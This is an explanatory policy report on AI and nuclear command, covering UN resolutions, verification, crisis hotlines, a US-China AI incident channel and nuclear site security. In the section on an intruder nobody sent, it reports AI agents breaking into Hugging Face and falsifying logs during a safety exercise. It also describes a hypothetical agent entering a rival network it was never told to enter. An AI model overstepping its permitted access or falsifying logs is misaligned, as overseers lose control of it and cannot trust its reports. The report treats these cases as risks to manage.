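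The American, British and French votes on the nuclear resolution look odd because its central demand resembles what the three countries promised in 2022. Differences in wording may partly explain the votes. The 2022 promise covers "critical" actions, while the resolution covers command systems as a whole. The resolution also begins by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and it describes human control as an interim measure. A government that plans to keep its weapons indefinitely could accept the principle of human control but reject that framing.

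Some states that did not oppose the resolution still criticised it. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland said it had voted in favour but thought the text ignored what is distinctive about human control of nuclear weapons and was vague about next steps. It also thought one paragraph confused general digital faults with weaknesses specific to AI. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the drafters had made the text much less ambitious to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which "still elected to turn their back".

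Switzerland's criticism is fair, because the resolution's demand for "control and oversight" is no more precise than the promises states had already made. The resolution's request that states publish how they apply the principle is more useful.

The resolution placed the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026, but it is unclear whether members have voted on a new text. The broader resolution led to informal exchanges among states in 2026, which Kimball calls inconclusive. At a conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons appealed to all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend.

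### The review conference and the summits

The 2026 NPT review conference was a better opportunity, because the five recognised nuclear-weapon states take part in it. It ended in May without an agreed outcome, the third failure in a row. Kimball blames those five states, which removed every passage that would have committed them to start disarmament negotiations or even to pursue discussions urgently. The failure was still a concern in October, when Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reported that the First Committee had passed a resolution referring to it by 150 votes to 7.

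The American, Russian and French statements on human control appeared in national reports to the conference, so they remained on record after it collapsed. But each government wrote its own statement, and they did not have to agree on whether to say "in the loop" or "decisive role".

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. The Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action repeats the 2022 wording on "informing and executing" almost exactly. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan all endorsed the Blueprint, so Pakistan has accepted a broader principle than the one in its own statement. Kimball thinks the summits have done important work but lack American, Russian and Chinese support and cover too many subjects to deal properly with nuclear weapons.

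The United States also led a 2023 Political Declaration on military AI. An early draft included the 2022 formula, but the published version does not. Su and colleagues report that officials from states without nuclear weapons had objected privately, because a rule that humans must decide might seem to legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons. Their worry is understandable, but leaving the sentence out did not make nuclear use less legitimate, and it lost a chance to get many more governments to support the broader formula.

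### Russia's objection to undefined terms

In December 2024 Russia told the United Nations that it considered human control an important constraint on weapons with AI. But it opposed putting several common phrases into international agreements, including "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement" and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". It objected that international law does not clearly define them.

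Russia is right that there are no agreed definitions, and the Arms Control Association, which wants much stricter rules, agrees. Other governments also like to keep their options open. Britain says that human involvement in conventional weapons will vary with the weapon and the situation, and the Pentagon prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "control".

Russia has also argued that it is too early to discuss frameworks for governing AI because states lack a common understanding. But the lack of agreed definitions is a reason to negotiate them, and talks would never start if states had to understand each other first. Russia's own phrase, "decisive role", is no clearer than the phrases it rejects. Su and colleagues note that some observers suspect Russia of wanting to preserve a possible military advantage.

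Negotiations over human control of weapons can be slow. States have discussed human control over autonomous conventional weapons since 2014. América TeVé's *Naciones en la ONU sobre robots asesinos con IA acuerdan más diálogos* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that states at a conference in November agreed only to work on a possible agreement by 2028. Decisions in these talks require consensus, so any one state can block them.

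Those talks have at least produced useful raw material. A 2024 UN report lists what states think an operator needs, including enough information about the weapon and the situation, the ability to exercise judgment, and the power to change the mission or switch the system off. Nuclear-armed states could turn that list into rules for the three cases:

- **Launch:** no weapon launches unless an authorised leader has ordered it after learning of the attack, and people carry out the order.
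- **Attack assessment:** no assessment reaches the leader as confirmed until an officer has compared it with sensor data that the AI has not processed.
- **Options:** a named officer answers for every option on the list, and the list shows which parts AI drafted.

These rules would answer much of Russia's objection, because each describes an action that someone either took or did not take. But the launch rule would also ban a system like Perimeter, so Russia might reject it for a reason unrelated to definitions.

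### Why verification is difficult

An inspector can count missiles because they are large, expensive and slow to build. But operators can copy a program in seconds, and a single setting may determine whether it advises an officer or launches a missile. They can change that setting after the inspector leaves.

Random inspections can be much less likely to catch a forbidden launch program than a missile violation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10 of a state's 100 missile launchers break an agreement. Inspectors who check 10 launchers at random have about a 67% chance of finding at least one violation. Now suppose a forbidden launch program is on 1 of the state's 1,000 command computers. Inspectors who check 10 computers at random have a 1% chance of picking the right one, and they would still have to recognise the program. One computer may be enough to automate a launch,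 whereas a state usually has to cheat on many missiles to gain much.

Human procedures are no easier to check. A log may show that an officer approved an assessment, but not whether the officer read it. Officers may also take ten minutes to approve an assessment while foreign observers are watching, but only ten seconds in a crisis. States also will not let rivals read their real launch software.

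Verification of human control will therefore be much weaker than verification of missile numbers. It can still provide some evidence.

Declarations are the easiest place to start. Su and colleagues propose that each nuclear-armed state publish its strategy for using AI in this field, perhaps with the endorsement of the UN Security Council. A useful declaration would cover warning, assessment, planning, communications and launch, stating for each whether AI is in use and what a person must do. A declaration would not prove on its own that a state was telling the truth, but a false one would carry some risk, because a leaked contract or a defector might expose it. A state that changed its declaration would also have to explain why, and rivals would learn something from any item it left blank.

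**Demonstrations** work best for physical arrangements. Kimball suggests that AI used for early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority. Visitors to a command post could check this separation without reading any code, by looking at which cables and radio links enter the launch equipment. They would learn nothing about other command posts, and the separation would not stop a false AI assessment from persuading a president.

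**Exchanges of test practice** would show how seriously a state takes the problem. Su and colleagues want nuclear-armed states to share good practice and develop common standards for testing. Two rivals could build an imitation warning system that contained no secrets, hide faults in it and let each side's testers look for them. They could also tell each other how they test their own officers, including how long an officer gets to check an AI assessment and what share of planted errors the officer must catch, without revealing the officers' scores. These exchanges would not prove that a state applied the same standards to its real systems, but a rival would have good reason to worry about a state that had no testing methods to describe.

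Su and colleagues also propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which they believe no state has yet put into operation. The ban would extend to vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that states could not avoid it by relabelling them. A ban on vehicles is easier to monitor than a rule about software in a bunker, because other states can watch vehicles being built and tested. The obvious candidate for a ban is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead. The American delegate complained that Russia was testing it while the First Committee was meeting in 2025. Observers could count the drones but could not easily tell whether they needed a human signal before attacking. The ban would therefore have to cover the vehicle itself, and Russia would have to give up a weapon it has spent years developing.

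Su and colleagues also think a shutdown mechanism could prevent unintended escalation in the nuclear domain. It would be similar to a commitment technology companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which people have likened to a kill switch for dangerous AI models. But the switch should turn off only the AI tool. If it could disable the weapons or their communications, an attacker would try to trigger it, which would threaten the "always" half of the always/never rule.

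Su and colleagues consider a new forum for these issues unrealistic while relations between states are so poor. Existing forums have gaps; the NPT, for instance, leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. But states can make declarations without a forum, and without exposing secrets. India has already published an outline of its nuclear command, in which only a political council can authorise nuclear use and an executive council advises it. India could add a line on whether AI helps to prepare that advice, and who checks it.

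## Hotlines and incident agreements between rivals

Governments make their promises about human control in calm times. If a state then launches a missile by mistake, or its software is found inside a rival's command network, it may have only minutes to convince the rival that nobody ordered an attack.

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union had no quick way to exchange messages. Nikita Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, which helped resolve the Cuban Missile Crisis, took around half a day to reach President Kennedy in full. Two days later Khrushchev had another message read out on Moscow radio because that was faster. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line.

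### What makes a crisis channel work

The 1963 hotline used teleprinters rather than the red telephone shown in films, because a written message leaves less room for a misheard word or an angry tone. Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiving side translated. The two governments exchanged encryption keys in advance, so a message that decoded properly almost certainly came from the other end of the line. Operators were on duty day and night and tested the line every hour, so they would probably find a fault before a crisis began. These choices remain useful, because someone using AI to imitate a leader would still lack the key.

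A message that arrives safely may still not be believed, so it helps if the recipient can check it. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. American carrier aircraft took off towards it, and Soviet forces nearby might have thought that the United States was joining the war. President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the planes were only going to investigate. Soviet forces could watch where the planes went and would soon have discovered a lie.

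A 1971 US-Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war specified which events called for a message, which the hotline agreement had not done. Each side must notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and the weapon's owner must try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each must also report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems or their communications, if these could create a risk of nuclear war.

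The clause on interference is more than fifty years old, but it would apply well to an AI intrusion into a warning network. It requires the victim to notify the other side, which gives that side a chance to explain before anyone acts. China is not a party to the agreement.

A hotline between leaders is too high-level for routine messages. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. Their staff exchange notices in fixed formats, so both sides know what each entry means, and the steady flow of routine messages keeps them in practice. In 2013 the centres also took on cyber incidents. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the US election, but the press reported at the time that the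 warning went through the centres' cyber link.

### What survived New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The older channels operate under separate agreements with no expiry date.

| Channel or agreement | What it carries | Position after February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Messages between leaders | Still in place |
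| Accidents agreement (1971) | Notice of nuclear accidents, unidentified objects and interference with warning systems | Still in force |
| Risk reduction centres (1987) | Routine notices, and cyber incidents since 2013 | Still in place |
| Launch notification agreement (1988) | At least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches | Still in force; Russia said in 2023 that it would keep to it |
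| New START notices | Movements and changes in strategic forces | Ended |

The expiry changed little, because Russia had suspended the treaty in 2023. By that summer both sides had stopped sending the notices it required, after exchanging more than 25,000. The best public evidence that the centres kept working is the warning Russia sent on 21 November 2024 before it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon confirmed that the warning came through the risk reduction channels shortly before the launch, and the Kremlin said it was sent 30 minutes before. The missile could have carried nuclear warheads, and the United States was arming Ukraine at the time. The day before the launch, the Kremlin's spokesman had said that the leaders' hotline existed but was not in use.

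The end of the New START notices still leaves the centres' staff with less practice and less routine contact. The treaty had also barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other equipment the other used to verify compliance.

### The missile that India fired by accident

On 9 March 2022 an Indian supersonic cruise missile flew into Pakistan. It was a BrahMos, the type India used against Pakistani air bases three years later, but it carried no warhead. Pakistan's military said its radars tracked the missile from Sirsa in northern India. It came down near Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan, less than seven minutes after launch. It damaged property but hurt nobody.

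The Indian and Pakistani armies' heads of operations have a hotline that their staffs use every week, but India did not use it to warn Pakistan about the missile. Pakistan's military announced the incident on 10 March. India publicly acknowledged it the next day and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. According to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something about the launch looked wrong.

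The two countries' written agreements did not help either. A 2005 agreement requires advance notice of ballistic missile tests, but this was a cruise missile and not a test. A 2007 agreement covers accidents involving nuclear weapons, but the missile was not carrying one. Both agreements cover particular weapons, but the danger was that Pakistan could not identify the missile in time.

Nobody has fully explained why India did not call. The army runs the hotline but the air force fired the missile, so perhaps nobody who knew what had happened had the authority to use the line. The hotline worked well on 10 May 2025, when Pakistan's head of operations called his Indian counterpart and they agreed to stop that month's fighting.

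India turned down Pakistan's request for a joint investigation. In August 2022 the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers, saying they had departed from standard procedures. In later court papers, it said the missiles' combat connectors had stayed plugged in. The first official explanation was therefore incomplete at best. A government rarely knows the cause right after an accident, so its first message should leave the cause out. Pakistan mainly needed to know that the launch was a mistake, that the missile was unarmed and that no more were coming.

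### CATALINK

A crisis may also destroy the equipment that carries the messages. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed CATALINK, a network that leaders could use when other links have failed. They would type short messages on a simple device with few functions for a hacker to attack. Relays would pass the messages along by radio instead of the public internet, and the connection would survive the loss of some relays. Rivals could inspect the designs, and several states could share the network, whereas the 1963 hotline serves only two.

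CATALINK is still a proposal, and no nuclear-armed state has publicly adopted it. Its open designs are a sensible answer to the worry that a rival's equipment might contain a back door. But India did not use its working hotline in March 2022, and better equipment would not have changed that. CATALINK would be most useful in a war that had already destroyed the ordinary links, when leaders would need some way to agree to stop fighting.

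### The Trump and Xi channel

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held their countries' first dialogue on AI under this arrangement in New York in September 2026, as part of trade talks. President Xi Jinping then paid a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

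The American statement uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua kept "AI". The difference could cause trouble in a written agreement, because elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than any human. An official could argue that the agreement did not cover a fairly ordinary program that broke into a network.

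Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The reported agreement is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

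The officials' dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No public account of it had appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place or produced anything. The known results of November are an unwritten understanding between the leaders and a general promise to cooperate more on AI, which appears in the Chinese summary of their talks.

Much of the channel's design also seems unsettled. Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese social media account linked to state television, says the two sides need to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, since it cannot share information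 it doesn't have. The channel would also need technical staff.

Bessent and He run economic policy, so they may be suited to negotiating an agreement but not to handling an urgent report at night about a nuclear network. That report should go to a military duty officer who can reach the national leader. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that communication about such an incident should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

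### An intruder that nobody sent

Shortly before the Washington summit, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for this kind of incident. Both take part in a US-Chinese dialogue of experts whose work helps to inform official talks. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes the main ideas:

- Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.
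- Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems.
- Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. A hypothetical case shows how much the proposals could do. During a crisis over Taiwan, an American officer tells an AI agent to trace an intruder in a US military network and stop the attack. The agent follows the trail into a Chinese network, which nobody told it to enter. That network carries both conventional and nuclear orders. Chinese engineers find the agent but do not know whether it is spying or attacking.

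The case is plausible. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

Sisson's rule seems to forbid what happened, but an American lawyer might disagree, because a human started the operation and told the agent to stop an attack. This is why the two sides need Jiang's shared definition, which should require a person to approve each network the agent enters, not just the general goal. The rule should cover entry as well as attack, because the Chinese engineers cannot tell one from the other in time.

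A written rule would not stop a malfunctioning agent, so operators would have to build the rule into the agent's permissions. A list of permitted networks is much better for this than a list of forbidden ones, because the agent stays out of every network not listed and neither side has to reveal anything. A list of forbidden networks would require China to tell the United States which of its computers carry nuclear orders, and it will not do that. A government can adopt a list of permitted networks without waiting for an agreement.

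If the agent gets in anyway, the two sides need to talk. The Americans may not know what has happened, especially if the agent has falsified its logs, so both sides must be able to use the hotline to ask about an incident as well as to admit to one. China may not know whom to ask. The trail could lead to a hijacked computer in a third country, or the agent could run on a model that anyone can download. Asking Washington is still worthwhile, but a denial proves little, because a guilty government would also deny responsibility.

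### Would anyone believe the message?

An attacker might send a false apology to buy time, so an explanation is evidence of innocence only to the extent that an innocent government is more likely to send it than a guilty one.

Suppose Chinese officers start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. They expect the United States to send an explanation in 90% of accidents, and a false one in 50% of deliberate attacks. All these numbers are invented. The chance that the intrusion was deliberate then becomes:

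- if an explanation arrives: (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.10 ÷ 0.82, or about 12%
- if nothing arrives: (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or about 56%

Words alone are only mildly reassuring. The message would be more convincing if the Americans also revealed how the agent got in and withdrew it at a time announced in advance, which the Chinese engineers could check. If the United States would do this in 70% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to 0.01 ÷ 0.57, or about 2%. These steps are convincing because the sender gives up a way into the network. However, an attacker with several other ways in could give one up and still have access. If attackers would do so 30% of the time, the chance rises to about 10%.

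Silence has the largest effect in this example, which is worrying because China has left American calls unanswered before. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in the Straits Times, questions the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with Washington until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. American officers waiting for an answer could mistake this bureaucratic delay for a sign of guilt.

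A new hotline would not change that habit, but a prepared holding message might get around it. Both governments could authorise their duty officers to reply at once, without seeking approval, that they have received the message, are investigating and will write again at a stated time. A cautious hierarchy could accept this much more easily than giving an explanation, because the reply contains no admission. The two sides should also test the line every day and hold joint exercises in which one side reports an imaginary incident. If replies are slow even then, each government will at least know not to read too much into a delay.

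### Pledges to leave command networks alone

Jiang's red line would ban attacks that AI starts on its own but still allow attacks ordered by a general. A broader pledge would forbid any cyber attack on a rival's nuclear command network. The United States has no public agreement with Russia or China that specifically forbids such attacks. The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires each side to report signs of interference but does not prohibit it.

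A broader pledge would be useful because an attack on the networks that carry nuclear orders can make a rival fear losing its ability to retaliate. One objection is that a government may want the option of disrupting enemy launches if a nuclear war has already begun. Entanglement is another problem, because many of these networks also carry conventional military traffic. A promise to spare them all would protect that traffic too, and a state could route more of it through them to shield it. Spying on the networks is even harder to rule out, since each side wants to know whether the other is preparing to strike.

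A pledge limited to peacetime and crises short of nuclear war would avoid the first problem. It would still be hard to verify, and the September agreements have no enforcement or verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks. Voluntary measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

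Lack of enforcement weakens a pledge much more than a hotline. A government that has had a real accident wants its rival to know, so it has good reason to call even if nothing forces it to. But a government that has secretly gained access to a rival's command network benefits from keeping that access, and may expect never to be caught. The pledge would work mainly inside each government, by giving lawyers and commanders a reason to refuse an operation and by requiring a senior official to approve any exception.

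## Protecting nuclear material, plants and weapons knowledge

Hotlines and pledges between governments cannot stop a gang from stealing plutonium or an employee from wrecking a reactor, so every state with nuclear sites also has to guard them. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, held workshops with nuclear security specialists, who named the two worst outcomes as theft of material usable in a bomb and sabotage that releases a lot of radiation. The Forum's summary, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), concludes that AI is more likely to speed up these old threats than to create new ones.

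### How a site protects itself

Protecting nuclear material starts with bookkeeping. The operator takes the amount it had at the start of the year, adds what arrived, subtracts what left and compares the result with what it measures. Staff can count sealed fuel rods, but they have to weigh and sample powders and liquids, which is never exact. In an invented example, a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms, receives 1,000 and ships 990. It should have 210 kilograms left, but the operator measures 207. If the total measurement error is typically about 3 kilograms, a shortfall at least this large would appear about one year in six even if nothing was stolen. Bookkeeping can reveal a large theft, but it may miss a small one, and it can detect a theft only after the material is gone.

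Alarms, barriers and guards can stop a theft in progress only if the guards arrive in time. Suppose intruders need 12 minutes to get from the fence to the material, and guards need 8 minutes to respond to an alarm. If the fence alarm works, the guards arrive with 4 minutes to spare. If someone has disabled it and the first alarm comes from an inner door, when the intruders are 6 minutes from the material, the guards arrive 2 minutes late. A thicker wall helps little if the intruders get through it before anyone notices them. The Frontier Model Forum describes two principles behind the usual design. Defence in depth uses several independent layers so that no single failure is enough to let a theft succeed, and the graded approach gives the most dangerous material the strictest protection.

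Layers of security can still fail together if the people running them stop paying attention. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium. Sensors detected them, but the guards were used to false alarms, and a camera that should have shown the intruders was broken.

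Fences do not stop insiders. In August 2014 someone at Belgium's Doel power plant drained the oil from a turbine, and the damage kept the reactor shut for months. Investigators suspected an insider but never publicly identified one. Operators try to reduce the risk from insiders by vetting staff, requiring two people for sensitive work, and separating duties so that whoever moves material cannot also alter its record.

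A regulator sets security requirements, inspects sites and can order changes. It needs to be independent of the operator, because the operator pays for guards every year but doesn't see the attacks they prevent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also stages mock attacks, which test the guards better than reviewing paperwork does.

### The attacker that operators must plan for

No site can resist every possible attacker, so the state has to decide which ones the operator must be able to defeat. Its description of these attackers is called the design basis threat. According to the IAEA's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)*, it covers the capabilities of insiders and outsiders who might attempt theft or sabotage. It might specify how many attackers there are, what weapons and tools they carry, and whether an employee helps them. The United States has two design basis threats, one for sabotage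 and one for theft of the most sensitive material, according to the NRC's *Threat Assessment*. Governments keep the details secret.

The design basis threat also divides responsibility between operators, who must handle attackers up to that level, and the state, which is responsible for anything stronger. American rules, for example, do not require power companies to defend their reactors against an enemy state. That is sensible for bombers and cruise missiles, but drones make the boundary harder to draw because a small group can now buy a capability that once only an air force had.

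A drone can fly in seconds over a fence meant to delay intruders for several minutes, and it may not need to enter the protected area to cause damage. On 17 May 2026 a drone damaged an electrical generator outside the inner perimeter of the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates. World Nuclear News' *Military action near nuclear plants puts external power needs in spotlight* (2026) quotes Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, as saying the country "never imagined in their wildest dreams" such an attack.

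Power lines are exposed too. Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces have held since March 2022, had lost all external power 17 times by early June 2026, each time relying on emergency diesel generators for cooling and other essential safety functions. The IAEA negotiated a local ceasefire, its sixth there, so workers could repair a line whose pylons stood across the front. Drones have also caused damage near Iran's Bushehr plant. None of the incidents at the three plants released radiation.

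Grossi did not think that safety standards needed a major overhaul, but expected experts to review the layout of external power lines. That response seems too modest for security planning. The operators at Barakah responded well and the reactors' own defences held, but a design basis threat that covers only the area inside the fence leaves out external equipment the plant depends on. In September 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the IAEA's General Conference that attacks on nuclear facilities were rising, as China Daily's *IAEA General Conference opens amid growing nuclear proliferation concerns* (2026) reports.

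Cyber attacks have also reached nuclear plants. In 2019 malware built for spying got into the administrative network of India's Kudankulam plant. The reactor controls were on a separate network and kept working normally. NDTV's *Nuclear Plants Were Hacked, Working To Prevent It* points out that attackers can still get across such a separation with an infected device or a stolen password. Stuxnet had already done so when it damaged Iranian enrichment equipment. Small modular reactors, a newer type that many countries want to build, may increase the risk because they rely more on automation and some allow remote operation.

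According to the Frontier Model Forum, AI could help an attacker piece together a site's weak points from scattered public documents, plan an attack, or write convincing messages to deceive employees. Civilian plants have traditionally told the public a good deal about their operations, which was less risky when someone had to request and read each document. Britain's 2026 National Risk Register lists AI-enhanced cyber attacks and insiders among the threats to its civil nuclear plants, as Pashby (2026) reports in *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*.

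### Why the rules fall behind

The IAEA's guide to the design basis threat shows how slow revision can be. The agency published it in 2009, and *Development, Use and Maintenance of Threat Assessment and Design Basis Threat* (2016), an internal document, proposed a revision that March. The new edition, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), came out five years later. National rules can also be slow to change. In 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for a stronger attacker, and it finished the formal rule in 2007.

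Each stage has its own reason for delay. Intelligence agencies must agree on what attackers can do, and the regulator must turn that into requirements without revealing secrets. Operators then question the cost, build new barriers and retrain guards. A regulator that knows about drones may still need other agencies to act, because aviation and radio laws often forbid private guards from jamming drones or shooting them down.

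The NRC reviews the threat environment every year, but at the rate the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete on their own grows nearly sixfold between reviews. In June 2026 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research organisation, brought together regulators, operators and AI specialists. VCDNP's *Managing Cybersecurity for Nuclear Security in the Age of AI* (2026) reports concern that regulators were lagging behind AI developers and nuclear security professionals were falling behind their adversaries.

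Some of the slowness is useful, since an operator cannot rebuild a wall every year. Regulators could keep the physical part of the threat stable and update the computer part separately, at least once a year. They could also describe what an attacker has achieved instead of which tool the attacker used. A requirement to assume that attackers know the layout of the site and have one employee's password would remain useful whichever AI model they used. Participants in Vienna likewise discussed how to regulate the risks without writing rules for particular technologies.

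The IAEA has begun work on the security of AI inside plants. It held a conference on computer security in May 2026, where VCDNP organised a panel on regulating AI. Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* describes a research project that will look for vulnerabilities in the AI systems plants use and develop ways to protect those systems. These efforts may produce good guidance, but each state will decide whether to follow it.

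### Who can require protection, and who can inspect

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, completed in 1979, mainly required states to protect civilian material during international transport and to treat theft as a crime. A 2005 amendment extended it to material used or stored within a country and to sabotage of civilian facilities. The convention still doesn't cover military material, which makes up most of the world's weapons-usable stock. The amendment also excludes what armed forces do in a war, so attacks like those near Zaporizhzhia are governed by the laws of war instead.

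In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It requires "appropriate effective" protection of related materials but does not define that phrase.

The IAEA publishes detailed recommendations and guides. A state can also invite an advisory mission, in which foreign specialists visit its sites, compare them with the guidance and write a confidential report. The agency has run more than 100 such missions since the mid-1990s.

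Safeguards are a separate part of the IAEA's work. Inspectors check a state's declarations, take samples, and install cameras and seals to see whether the government itself has diverted material to weapons.

| Instrument | Is it binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical protection convention and 2005 amendment | Yes, for states that have joined | No inspectors; states meet to review it |
| Resolution 1540 | Yes, for all states | A UN committee reads states' own reports |
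| IAEA security guidance | No, unless a state writes it into law or a contract | The national regulator |
| IAEA advisory missions | No | Invited specialists, who advise only |
| IAEA safeguards | Yes, for states with an agreement | IAEA inspectors |

The standards and the checking are therefore more voluntary than the basic duty to protect material. Inspection rules differ between safeguards and physical protection mainly because the suspect differs. Under safeguards the suspect is the government, so its neighbours want outside inspectors, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept them. Physical protection is meant to stop thieves, which the government has its own reasons to do, and it fears that a foreign inspector's list of weaknesses would help them.

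That argument has limits, because a bomb made from one country's stolen uranium could go off in another. States could protect the secrets and still accept more scrutiny, for example by publishing the date of each advisory mission and the share of its recommendations they have carried out.

Legally binding safeguards give the IAEA grounds to complain to the United Nations when a state does not comply, but they do not guarantee inspectors access. In September, CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) reported that the IAEA was asking the United Nations to hold Iran accountable for failing to meet its safeguards obligations. According to *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026), Grossi wrote that the agency had carried out no field verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at Bushehr in June.

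### The Nuclear Security Summits

From 2010 to 2016 the United States tried to make up for weak international rules by bringing national leaders together. President Obama hosted the first summit in Washington in 2010, with 47 countries present, and others followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Each leader brought specific promises, such as giving up a stock of uranium or inviting an advisory mission, instead of negotiating a treaty. Groups of countries made joint promises too. At the next summit, leaders reported on what they had done.

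Obama said at the last summit that states had made some 260 commitments and carried out three-quarters of them. Governments reported most of this progress themselves, so the removal of material from a country is better evidence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counted 32 states with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material in early 2012 and 24 in 2016.

The summits did not cause all of that, since American programmes to remove such material began earlier. But the dates suggest that the deadlines helped. Ukraine had promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium, and the last of it left in March 2012, days before the leaders met in Seoul. The 2005 amendment, which had lacked enough ratifications for years, came into force in May 2016, five weeks after the final summit.

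The method had gaps. It concentrated on civilian material, no one could compel a state to make a promise, and Russia, which has the largest stock of weapons-usable material, stayed away in 2016. In 2014, 35 states went further and promised to meet the aims of the IAEA's recommendations, but they were a minority of the agency's members.

After the summits ended in 2016, leaders no longer faced deadlines. Officials kept in touch through a contact group, and the IAEA took over the high-level conferences, but its 2024 conference ended without an agreed ministerial declaration. A network against nuclear terrorism led jointly by the United States and Russia stopped meeting after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The number of states with weapons-usable material fell to 22 by 2018 and was still 22 in 2023. Some of that slowdown was inevitable, because states removed the easiest stocks first.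 Still, a smaller group of willing states could bring back the most useful part of the summits, a fixed date on which leaders must report in front of one another.

### AI and the inspectors

The IAEA's inspectors have more to check every year. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images. The agency expects that nuclear power capacity could more than triple by 2060. Grossi told NDTV that the agency could not hire 50 more inspectors each time a new reactor started, so it had to use AI, with its experts checking the results.

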